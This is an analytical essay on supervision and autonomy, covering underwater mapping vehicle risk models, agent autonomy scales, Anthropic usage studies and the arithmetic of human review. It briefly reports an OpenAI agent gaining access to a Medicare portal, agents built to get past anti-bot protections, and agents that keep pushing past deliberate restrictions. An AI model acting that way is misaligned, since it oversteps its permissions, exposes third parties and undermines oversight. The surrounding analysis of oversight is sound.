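The National Oceanography Centre had never lost Autosub3, so it couldn't calculate the vehicle's risk from past losses. But it had records of 67 faults over about 2,184 kilometres, all in open water. Faults occurred on average every 32 kilometres, or roughly every five hours, though many of the trips were deliberately demanding reliability trials. Brito and Griffiths point out that these averages don't show how serious the faults were.

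Human error causes some of the faults in vehicles that nobody is watching, and it accounted for about 10% of the 67 faults. On one mission, Autosub3 spent most of its time circling at depth because its rudder motor had overheated and seized. Someone had set the motor's current limit at 3 amps instead of 0.3, which may have caused some of the damage.

To estimate how serious the faults were, the centre asked eight outside experts to consider 63 of them. The experts gave the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in each of four environments. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor later published the method in a journal article, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (2010). The first column of figures below is a simple average of the eight experts' own averages.

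| Environment | Average chance that a fault leads to loss | Lowest and highest expert averages |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2.2% | 0.2% and 7.2% |
| Coastal water | 2.7% | 0.3% and 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 1.7% and 28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7% and 39% |

The experts considered the same faults in every environment, so the twelvefold difference between open water and an ice shelf comes entirely from the surroundings. Ice prevents a broken vehicle from surfacing and people from rescuing it.

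The experts disagreed so much that the researchers divided them into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model for each group. Both models used a modified version of the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use to work out how many patients survive for a given time. Here, distance replaces time:

*S*(*r*) = the product of (1 − *P*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) for every fault up to distance *r*

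*S*(*r*) is the probability that the vehicle survives to distance *r*, *P*ᵢ is the experts' probability that fault *i* would lead to its loss, and *n*ᵢ is the number of cases still under observation. The usual version of the method counts each death as one, but this version counts each fault as a fraction of a loss, equal to *P*ᵢ. If 20 missions have reached 30 kilometres and one then has a fault with a 40% chance of losing the vehicle, the survival estimate is multiplied by 1 − 0.4/20, or 0.98.

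In the optimists' model for ice shelves, the vehicle's probability of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres but by only 2 points over the next 70. The engineers could therefore remove much of the risk by supervising the vehicle in open water for the first 30 kilometres, where they could recover it if something broke. If it got through that stretch, its chance of surviving the next 70 kilometres was about 0.88/0.90, or 98%.

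For the least ambitious set of missions, the optimists' model initially put the chance of losing the vehicle at 26% and the pessimists' at 56%, while the director was willing to accept 10%. For the most ambitious set, the figures were 64% and 96%, against a limit of 23%. The team redesigned a faulty actuator and calculated that monitoring distances of 28 to 48 kilometres, depending on the set, would bring the risk within the director's limits.

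After the collision, the centre's own experts judged that a similar incident would have a 58% chance of causing the loss of the vehicle. They added this to the model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each of the two remaining missions, or 9% for both. These figures seem too low. The survival curve that Brito and Griffiths published gives 5% only if the 100 kilometres under the ice include the 48 kilometres of monitoring. If the monitoring comes before those 100 kilometres, as planned, the same curve gives about 8% per mission and 16% for both. The director might still have approved the missions, since he had earlier accepted 20% for a full campaign, but the difference shows that a precise-looking risk estimate can mislead the person relying on it.

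The model also assumed that the new actuator had completely eliminated the old fault. Brito and Dawson (2020) observe that earlier researchers hadn't examined how reliably experts can judge whether a repair will work. Autosub3's safe return doesn't validate the estimates either, because a vehicle with a 16% chance of loss would come back about five times out of six.

### The loss of Ran

Another vehicle, the seven-metre Ran, belonging to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, did not come back. In 2022 it had produced the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier. According to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*, Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres back and forth beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf over 27 days, sometimes without any communication for over 24 hours.

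Ran returned to Antarctica in early 2024. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* explains that the team programmed each route in advance and made the dives harder in stages, starting near the seabed outside the ice and later approaching the ice. On the last planned dive, Ran did not appear at the meeting point. The crew interrupted the journey home to search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, for which Ran had collected data, reported that the vehicle was very likely still deep under Dotson.

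Ran's records were on board when it disappeared, so nobody knows whether the cause was a mechanical fault, a navigation error or a bad decision by the software, or whether a person with a live video link could have saved it. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually examine the car and its recorded data.

Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice when it disappeared, so it was lost once in a little over 40 attempts. That record is compatible with a true risk anywhere from well under 1% to about 13% per mission. Staged missions and long experience evidently didn't eliminate the risk, but a single loss is too little data to estimate how much they reduced it.

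The loss harmed the vehicle's owner and the research, but nobody was aboard or nearby under the ice. Ran had cost 38 million Swedish kronor, and insurance covered only its residual value, which was less than the price of a replacement. The scientists had returned to Dotson to see how the ice had changed since 2022, but managed to repeat only one dive.

Other failures could affect people. An uncrewed surface vessel might hit another ship, a danger that regulators have begun to address in an international code for autonomous ships. A mapping vehicle can also return safely with wrong depths, which could endanger a ship years later if they reached a nautical chart. Data errors are easier to correct than collisions because surveyors can catch them after a mission by checking whether depths agree where survey lines overlap.

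### Mapping vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Norway deployed its own deep-sea mapping vehicle for the first time in June 2026, after relying on private contractors. Offshore Engineer's *Norway Deploys New Deep-Sea Mapping AUV on First Expedition* (2026) reports that the vehicle, a HUGIN Superior, can dive to 6,000 metres and began work in the northern Norwegian Sea. The University of Bergen says the grant to buy it was 70 million Norwegian kroner. It belongs to the same family as Ran, which The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024) describes as a HUGIN variant.

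Saildrone announced in *Mapping the Mariana Islands* (2026) that it would help survey 13,000 square nautical miles (about 45,000 square kilometres) near the Pacific islands for the US ocean agency NOAA. Seapower reports that the work will use a Surveyor, a 20-metre uncrewed vessel. The Surveyor maps from the surface, so it captures less detail than a diving vehicle would, but people can stay in contact with it throughout.

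Experts in the same region chose the destinations for a much smaller diving vehicle. University of Rhode Island's *New autonomous vehicle helps advance understanding of the deep sea* (2025) describes several dives to more than 5,600 metres by a vehicle from the start-up Orpheus Ocean. The vehicle photographed mineral lumps on the seabed at sites where US government geologists had predicted them. The dives were the first direct observations of those sites, so they tested the geologists' predictions.

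These vehicles complement each other because mapping in more detail means covering less area. Nautilus Live's *Exploration of Deep-Sea Habitats Offshore the Mariana Islands (NA180)* (2026) reports that scientists mapped 37,069 square kilometres, or about 1,765 a day, during a 21-day expedition off the Marianas in July and August 2026. They also sent a remotely operated vehicle on seven dives totalling 114.5 hours and Sentry, an untethered vehicle, on four dives totalling 39.3 hours. A diving vehicle that maps a strip 300 metres wide at 1.8 metres a second covers only about 47 square kilometres in a day, so the ship's own sonar must have mapped nearly all of the expedition's total.

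For the same reason, diving vehicles can add little to a map of the whole ocean. Seabed 2030 (2026), an international project to complete that map, announced in April that it had mapped 28.7% of the ocean floor, after adding almost 5 million square kilometres in a year. At that pace, the rest would take about another 50 years. Uncrewed surface vessels might shorten this if they let survey organisations run more sonars without paying for more crewed ships. NOAA's *U.S. continues to close mapping gaps* describes a 2024 test in which people on shore operated several uncrewed vehicles to make mapping more efficient.

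### Mindell's case against full autonomy

David Mindell, an MIT historian and engineer who has worked on undersea robots, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is a misleading goal. In his view, automation changes what people do, and where and when they do it, rather than simply replacing them. He also rejects the idea that machines naturally progress from carrying people, to remote control, to working alone. A vehicle that seems to act alone still depends on the people who designed it, planned its mission and need its data, and he thinks engineers should aim for machines that work well with those people.

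Marine research in 2026 supports his first claim. The Mariana expedition used a cabled vehicle, an untethered one and a ship's sonar together, and the cabled vehicle did most of the diving. Untethered vehicles haven't made crewed ones obsolete either. Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026) describes how an untethered vehicle helped with a crewed dive near Bermuda in June by scouting the seabed before the submersible Alvin went down.

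Mission 431 also partly fits his account. People chose the route, set the acceptable risk, repaired the damage and decided how important the ridge was. A vehicle that made all those choices itself would have been little use to the glaciologists, who had specific questions to answer.

But once the vehicle hit the ice, a better division of work with the people on the ship couldn't have helped, because they couldn't reach it. The vehicle needed to detect the problem and find its own way out. The University of Gothenburg has drawn a similar lesson from losing Ran. Ran's replacement, due in the winter of 2026–27, will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Both changes improve what the vehicle can do alone.

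People will write the emergency rules too, as Mindell could point out. But if writing the software counts as taking part, people take part in everything any machine does, and no system could count against his view. His argument is more useful as advice about where to add autonomy. Engineers have good reason to make a vehicle as independent as they can under the ice, because help can't reach it there. They have much less reason to automate the choice of what to map, since the scientists have days on the ship to make that choice and are the ones who want the answer.

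## Software agents whose autonomy is a setting

Seawater limits how closely people can supervise a mapping vehicle, but a coding agent usually runs on a computer that its user can reach at any time. How closely people supervise the agent depends mostly on which actions it needs approval for before taking them.

The same coding agent, with the same model and tools, can be an advisory system in one session and a minimally supervised one in the next, depending on what its user allows it to do. Suppose a programmer wants to know why a payments program has become slow. In the morning, she lets the agent read the program's files but not change them. It suggests a likely cause and a fix, and she makes the fix herself. That evening, she allows the agent to edit files, run tests and try again whenever the tests fail, and then goes home.

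The agent's developer chooses the default autonomy setting and decides which other settings exist. An employer may rule some out, for instance by never letting an agent touch the live payments system. The user picks from what remains and can often set different rules for different actions, such as letting the agent read anything but making it ask before deleting a file. A label like "minimally supervised" therefore describes a session, or even one kind of action, better than it describes the product.

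### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang rate agents on a scale based on the user's role instead of the agent's abilities. To show that the role can change while everything else stays fixed, they imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer's screen. Its user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

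| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the work, finds the reports and analyses the data |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises the reports | Edits the plan, does the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time |
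| 3, consultant | Leads the work, but asks which topics to explore and checks its references with the user | Gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Lists beforehand which actions need approval, then answers the agent's requests |
| 5, observer | Produces the whole report, including code and charts | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

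The levels differ most clearly when something goes wrong. At level 2, an agent that can't open an article behind a paywall tells the user, who decides whether to get access or do without. A level 4 agent asks for login details where a site needs them and ignores any other article it can't open. A level 5 agent keeps trying solutions or finds an approach that doesn't need the article. The finished reports might look similar, but the level 5 user may never learn that an important source is missing. Such persistence is also dangerous if the obstacle is a deliberate restriction.

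Levels 3 and 4 can look alike because the agent asks questions at both, but the questions differ. Before writing, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation. Confirming takes the user less effort, but the agent's choice becomes the default.

Feng and colleagues' level 4 user, the "approver", hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or reaches an action that needs a sign-off. The name is easy to misread as meaning someone who approves every action. A user who switches from approving everything to approving only deletions and payments has therefore moved towards level 4, even though the approval box on the screen looks the same.

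"Observer" covers both someone who follows the log live, ready to switch the agent off, and someone who reads it the following week. Only the first could stop the agent in time, but the agent may have the same design in both cases, so it gets the same level on the scale.

### The scale in British finance

In July 2026, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) used the five roles to describe how AI could change banking, insurance and other consumer finance by 2030. Sheldon Mills led the review at the request of the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The review makes recommendations to the FCA but doesn't create rules.

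Mills gives an example for each role a customer can have. The software explains an account's features to an operator and works with a collaborator to compare savings products. It builds a plan for switching accounts and asks a consultant about their preferences, and it prepares the application or transfer for an approver. When the customer is an observer, the software carries out actions within agreed limits and keeps a log for review.

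The review describes the third role inconsistently. Its diagram follows Feng and colleagues, with the AI leading and the human giving guidance, but its executive summary has the AI comparing options and making recommendations "while the human decides". The summary's version is an ordinary advisory system, with the software as the consultant. A bank that read only the summary could classify a recommendation tool at level 3, the same level as an agent that does most of the work itself.

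The review also gives the observer more to do than the original scale does. Feng and colleagues leave a level 5 user with only an off switch, whereas Mills expects people to set limits in advance, monitor results and step in when a system exceeds those limits. He doesn't predict that all financial services will reach this point, and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit British regulation or public opinion. Firms will probably automate routine, easily reversed tasks first and keep stronger controls on actions that involve large sums or matter more to the customer.

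Consent also becomes less specific as autonomy increases. A customer who approves a transfer knows the amount and the destination, while one who tells an agent to keep their savings in the best available account consents in advance to transfers they haven't seen, possibly to banks they have never heard of. If one of those transfers goes badly, the bank can show that the customer agreed to the arrangement, but not that they understood this consequence.

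Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* summarises where the review expects existing rules to come under strain. The regime that makes senior managers at financial firms personally accountable becomes harder to apply at level 4, where managers find it difficult to oversee the software effectively. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers, also becomes harder to apply at that level because firms can't easily show that customers consented or that a product suited them. Other problems start at level 1, where many firms may already depend on the same few AI providers, so one provider's failure could affect them all, however carefully each firm's staff check the output.

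### Capability and permission

If autonomy is a setting, developers should be able to change it without changing what the agent can do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil turn this idea into a procedure for companies. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs approval.

Their procedure uses two five-level scales, one for capability and one for permission. Reviewers first grade what the agent can do, which limits how much it may do without people. Permission ranges from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people only set policies. The reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. When Zheng and colleagues applied the procedure to a data engineering agent in use at a company,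 the agent received a high capability grade but a lower permission level.

Much of the gap between the two grades comes from the consequences of a mistake. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible if it saves them to a system that keeps earlier versions, whereas commands to an industrial chemical process are not reversible. Two agents built on the same model could therefore warrant very different permissions.

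The ceiling is harder to defend. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, yet their table caps a simple pattern-recognition model at A1. Feng and colleagues describe a calculator agent that does sums in the background all day. It would probably exceed this cap without endangering anyone. A company needs to know whether a system can do its task reliably, and simple systems can be very reliable at simple tasks.

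Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy that does not clearly separate it from capability. A tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. A developer could therefore raise an agent's level by giving it a better model, without changing its approval rules. The test measures how much autonomy an agent can handle, which depends on its capability, rather than how much its designers allow.

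Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A certificate based on the test might give little information about whether the agent stops for permission. Feng and colleagues also point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

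Usage data suggest that an agent's capability influences how much autonomy people give it but is not the only factor. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But among all users, the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly over several months and did not jump when new models came out. They should have jumped if capability alone determined how long people let the agent work.

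### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, combined complete sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, with nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. For Claude Code, it measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

| Measure in Claude Code | Result |
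|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns interrupted, users with about 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns interrupted, more experienced users | About 9% |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000, October 2025 | Under 25 minutes |
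| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000, January 2026 | Over 45 minutes |

Most turns were therefore far too short for the user to be away for long, but a few were long enough for the user to attend a meeting. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users had different habits.

Experienced users manually approved actions less often and interrupted the agent more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But people who distrust automatic approval may also be more likely to stop using the agent before their 750th session, which could explain some of the difference. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and some users may have taken a while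 to change it. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default.

The interruption rate doesn't show how well users catch mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. To calculate a catch rate, Anthropic would also have to know how many mistakes users let through.

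The agent often stopped without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval accounted for 11%. These stops let the user redirect the work, but they happen only when the model detects that it is unsure. Like a driverless taxi's calls for help, they don't protect against mistakes the software misses.

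Among the actions by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is based on a loose definition of "in the loop" and probably overstates how much people took part. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the actions, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

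People also appeared to take part in fewer of the actions on harder tasks, with 67% on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. A complex task has more steps, which makes approving each one impractical and gives the agent more opportunities to go wrong.

Anthropic is studying its own product, so it can see complete sessions that outsiders can't, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. It concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, and advises governments against requiring human approval for every action. The first conclusion rests partly on a comparison with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured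 how long a task would take a human and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. Succeeding half the time in a test without real consequences is also weak grounds for letting an agent handle a company's customer records unsupervised.

Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. It also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, or see whether another company's staff later reviewed an agent's work. These gaps could make agents look more or less supervised than they were.

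A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), divides autonomy more usefully, by who made the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

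People who understood the subject better got more work out of each instruction. Sessions with apparent experts had about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. The expert sessions were also more likely to end in verifiable success, such as code that passed its tests. Expertise was graded by task, so the same person could be an expert in one session and a novice in the next. An autonomy setting that suits an accountant automating her own month-end checks might be a bad choice when she asks for help with a medical database.

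This second study excludes sessions in which the agent ran without user interaction, although Anthropic says they make up a substantial share of activity. Supervision is likely to be lowest in those sessions, so the reported division of decisions describes the more supervised part of the agent's work.

The AI Agent Index (2025), compiled outside the companies, documents 30 prominent agents. It places chat-based agents at levels 1 to 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Agents on business platforms shift the most between setup and use. People configure them at level 1 or 2, but once deployed they often run at levels 3 to 5, when an event can start them without a request and the person who configured them may be doing something else.

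These levels come from public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran no experiments on the agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 companies' entries. The researchers also selected agents partly for their autonomy and set a cut-off of 31 December 2025. The index, which is the latest edition, therefore describes what well-known products allowed at the end of 2025, not how much autonomy agents have in general or which settings people choose.

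The index counts 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of them. It found no third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Employers choosing a setting often can't find out how the agent behaves without supervision.

### When output outgrows review

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. If one engineer runs 50 agents that each finish a code change every hour, and a careful review takes ten minutes, the engineer can review only six of the 50 changes produced each hour. The other 44 must wait or be accepted, either after a quick glance or unread. If they all wait, the backlog reaches 352 changes after an eight-hour day.

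Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account of porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, describes one engineer supervising about 50 agent workflows. An engineer who divided an eight-hour day evenly among them would have less than ten minutes for each. In Anthropic's second study, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. At 240 words a minute, reading one turn of that length from each of 50 agents would take more than eight hours.

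An engineer in this position can still supervise the project by choosing its goals, deciding which tests the new program must pass and investigating failures. This method works well for a port if the old program shows what the new one should do, because software can compare the two automatically. But the engineer needs some other way to find mistakes that the tests don't cover.

A 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that get accepted) stayed flat, and so did the revert rate (the share that people later undo). The merge rate should have risen if reviewers had started to accept everything, and people would probably have undone more changes if the accepted work had become much worse.

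A flat revert rate can hide a growing number of bad changes. If 2% of changes need undoing and a team goes from 100 changes a month to 300, it has six bad changes instead of two. The rate also leaves out problems that nobody has noticed yet. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites an experiment with an earlier generation of coding tools in which developers who had AI help wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. A security flaw can remain in a program for years without causing a visible fault, and it wouldn't affect the revert rate until somebody found it.

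The two rates are therefore better evidence about obvious faults than about hidden ones. They also can't show whether the reviewers contributed anything, because a steady merge rate could result from careful reading or from reviewers accepting whatever passes automated tests.

Teams can respond by running fewer agents, asking for smaller changes or saving careful review for the riskiest parts of a program. They can also reduce the volume of review by giving some of it to another agent, but one built on the same model may miss the same mistakes, and someone still has to decide when to believe it. Adding more approval requests could make things worse, since Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions without much care. This is automation bias, with lack of time as an added cause that affects even sceptical reviewers.

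Software is also unusually easy to oversee. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal or financial document may take as much expertise as writing it. Mills warns that oversight in finance weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the software. A reviewer of insurance claims handled by 50 agents would face the same difficulties as the engineer, without a test to show whether each claim was decided fairly.

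### Oversight after the fact

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People discovered this only afterwards, and it was disclosed later still. Reviewing an agent's actions can help prevent a repeat, but it happens too late to stop the original access, so a discovery this late counts as a miss in a catch rate.

The two delays have different causes. How long an act goes undiscovered depends on whether anyone is monitoring the agent or the portal, and on whether their alarms detect what is happening. Disclosure may then be delayed because people need to investigate first or are reluctant to publish bad news. Better monitoring shortens only the first delay, but the people whose records a system holds can't take precautions until the second one ends.

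The incident also shows a gap in the five roles, which all describe the agent's user. Medicare wasn't the user, and neither it nor the patients who depend on it had an approval box, activity log or off switch for the agent. The AI Agent Index found no established standards for how agents should behave on other people's websites, and reported that some agents are designed to get past protections against automated visitors. A user who chooses to supervise an agent loosely can accept the risk to their own files, but can also expose people who never agreed to the risk.

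## Does less supervision mean more risk?

The Medicare incident seems to support a common view that AI systems become more dangerous as people supervise them less. The argument for that view runs as follows:

1. Every AI system makes some mistakes.
2. People who supervise a system catch some of its mistakes before they do harm.
3. If nobody supervises the system, those mistakes get through.
4. Unsupervised systems also act faster and more often, so they have more opportunities to make mistakes.
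5. So, other things equal, less supervision means more expected harm.

How often an AI system makes mistakes depends heavily on the conditions, so an error rate applies only to a system in particular conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed drones of this kind, because what the software had learned didn't carry over to the new course.

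The rest of the argument is less certain, because supervisors make mistakes too, other safeguards may catch what a supervisor would have caught, and companies don't choose at random which systems to supervise.

### When a reviewer does more good than harm

A reviewer reduces the number of wrong outcomes by correcting a system's errors, but increases it by overturning outputs that were right. A simple model adds up the errors that remain and the errors that the reviewer creates:

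Wrong outcomes = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *N* × (1 − *e*) × *w*

*N* is the number of cases, *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate. The wrongful-overturn rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Without review, there are 200 wrong outcomes. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 80, but adds 98 more by overturning 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs. The total is 178, so reviewing all 10,000 cases prevents a net 22 wrong outcomes.

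| Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 90% | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| 60% | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 49% | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| 30% | 140 | 98 | 238 |

Review makes the results worse if the reviewer catches fewer than 49% of wrong outputs. This system produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so overturning 1% of the correct outputs adds as many errors as catching 49% of the wrong ones removes. In general, review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if *c* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows the break-even catch rate when the reviewer overturns 1% of correct outputs.

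| System's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

When a developer improves a system, a useful reviewer can become harmful unless the reviewer also becomes more reluctant to overturn the system's outputs.

Catching more errors doesn't always make a system more accurate, as *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found in experiments with AI reviewers. One model produced answers, a reviewing model accepted or rejected them, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When a model reviewed its own answers, it detected the highest share of errors but didn't significantly improve accuracy, apparently because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement. Self-review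 took 6.6 rejections per useful correction, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer.

Self-review could have done more damage, but in 15 of the 18 cases where it rejected a correct answer, the first model returned the same answer again. An employee who can overwrite a system's output directly can replace a correct answer with a wrong one without the system answering again.

Besides automation bias and loss of skill, human reviewers face alarm fatigue and confusion about what the machine is doing. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider these problems manageable only if designers understand how they arise in a given system. ZEW's policy brief cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants couldn't identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The brief concludes that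 organisations should use human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in that specific case.

Few organisations have that proof, but they could collect it. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. If a reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though. They also don't measure the wrongful-overturn rate, so someone would have to recheck a sample of the reviewer's rejections as well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge staff.

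### Missed errors and false alarms

The model so far counts every wrong outcome equally, which is rarely realistic. In breast screening, a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary callback.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to include such differences when deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method compares the expected value of each choice. It requires the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. In its simplest form, with only the costs of mistakes, the comparison is between two values of:

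Expected cost per case = *p* × *m* × *C*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *C*ₐ

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* is the probability of missing one, *a* is the probability of a false alarm, and *C*ₘ and *C*ₐ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The catch rate is 1 − *m*, and *a* corresponds to the wrongful-overturn rate if every false alarm spoils a correct output.

Suppose a company could use an automatic check in place of the reviewer who catches 60% of errors. The check catches only 50% of errors but overturns just 0.2% of correct outputs. These figures are also invented.

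| In 10,000 cases | Human reviewer | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 80 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 98 | 20 |
| Cost if both mistakes count as 1 | 178 | 120 |
| Cost if a missed error counts as 10 | 898 | 1,020 |

The automatic check is better if a missed error and a wrongful overturn are equally bad, but the person becomes the better choice once a missed error is about four times as bad. A company could therefore be right to keep its reviewers even if another company with the same software and equally skilled staff is right to drop them.

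The company could also use both the reviewer and the automatic check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on the probability that the person and the AI both miss the same hazard. If the reviewer and the automatic check make unrelated mistakes, they will both miss 20% of the errors, or 40 out of 200. They would also overturn about 117 correct outputs. If a missed error counts as much as ten overturned correct outputs, the weighted total is about 517, far lower than for either alone. But if the automatic check misses every error that the person misses, 80 errors still get through, and the extra check only adds false alarms.

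Adding a human check can also change which machine settings work best. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a machine that alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone, but the analysis shows that this threshold isn't the best one for the machine and person together.

When a supervisor leaves, the number of mistakes that get through depends on what other checks remain and whether they catch what the supervisor used to notice.

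### Why the most autonomous system may not be the riskiest

Comparing two systems can test whether less supervision means more risk only if they differ in supervision alone, and they almost never do. Companies tend to remove supervision where the task is easy, the stakes are low or the software has a good record. A survey might therefore find fewer harmful errors among unsupervised systems, even if supervision would reduce harm in every system. It could also find the reverse, because a company might remove supervisors to save money.

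The volume of work usually changes too. Suppose the reviewer from the first example can handle 1,000 cases a day, which leaves about 18 wrong outcomes. The company then installs a better system with an error rate of 0.5%, stops the reviews and handles 10,000 cases a day. Each case is much less likely to go wrong, but the number of wrong outcomes rises to 50 a day. Whether the public is worse off depends partly on what would otherwise have happened to the other 9,000 cases.

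A small mistake can also cascade through a workflow because agents work quickly and across many systems at once, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Counting only the initial errors would therefore underestimate the harm.

The likely harm also depends on how severe an error is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and whether copies of the system repeat it. The comparison below covers three of the recurring examples and relies on rough judgments, not measurements.

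| | Driver-assistance system | Content recommender | Mapping vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision while it acts | A driver watches | Nobody reviews individual selections | Often nobody can reach it |
| Worst likely result of one error | Death | Usually trivial, sometimes serious | Loss of the vehicle |
| Can people undo it? | No | Partly, but not once people have acted on what they saw | Usually for bad data, sometimes not for a lost vehicle |
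| Time to prevent harm | Seconds | None before the user sees the item | Hours or days for bad data, often none for a collision under ice |
| People exposed | Occupants and nearby road users | Potentially millions | Usually few or none |
| Do copies repeat the error? | Yes, across cars with the same software | Yes, across users | Possibly, but fleets are small |

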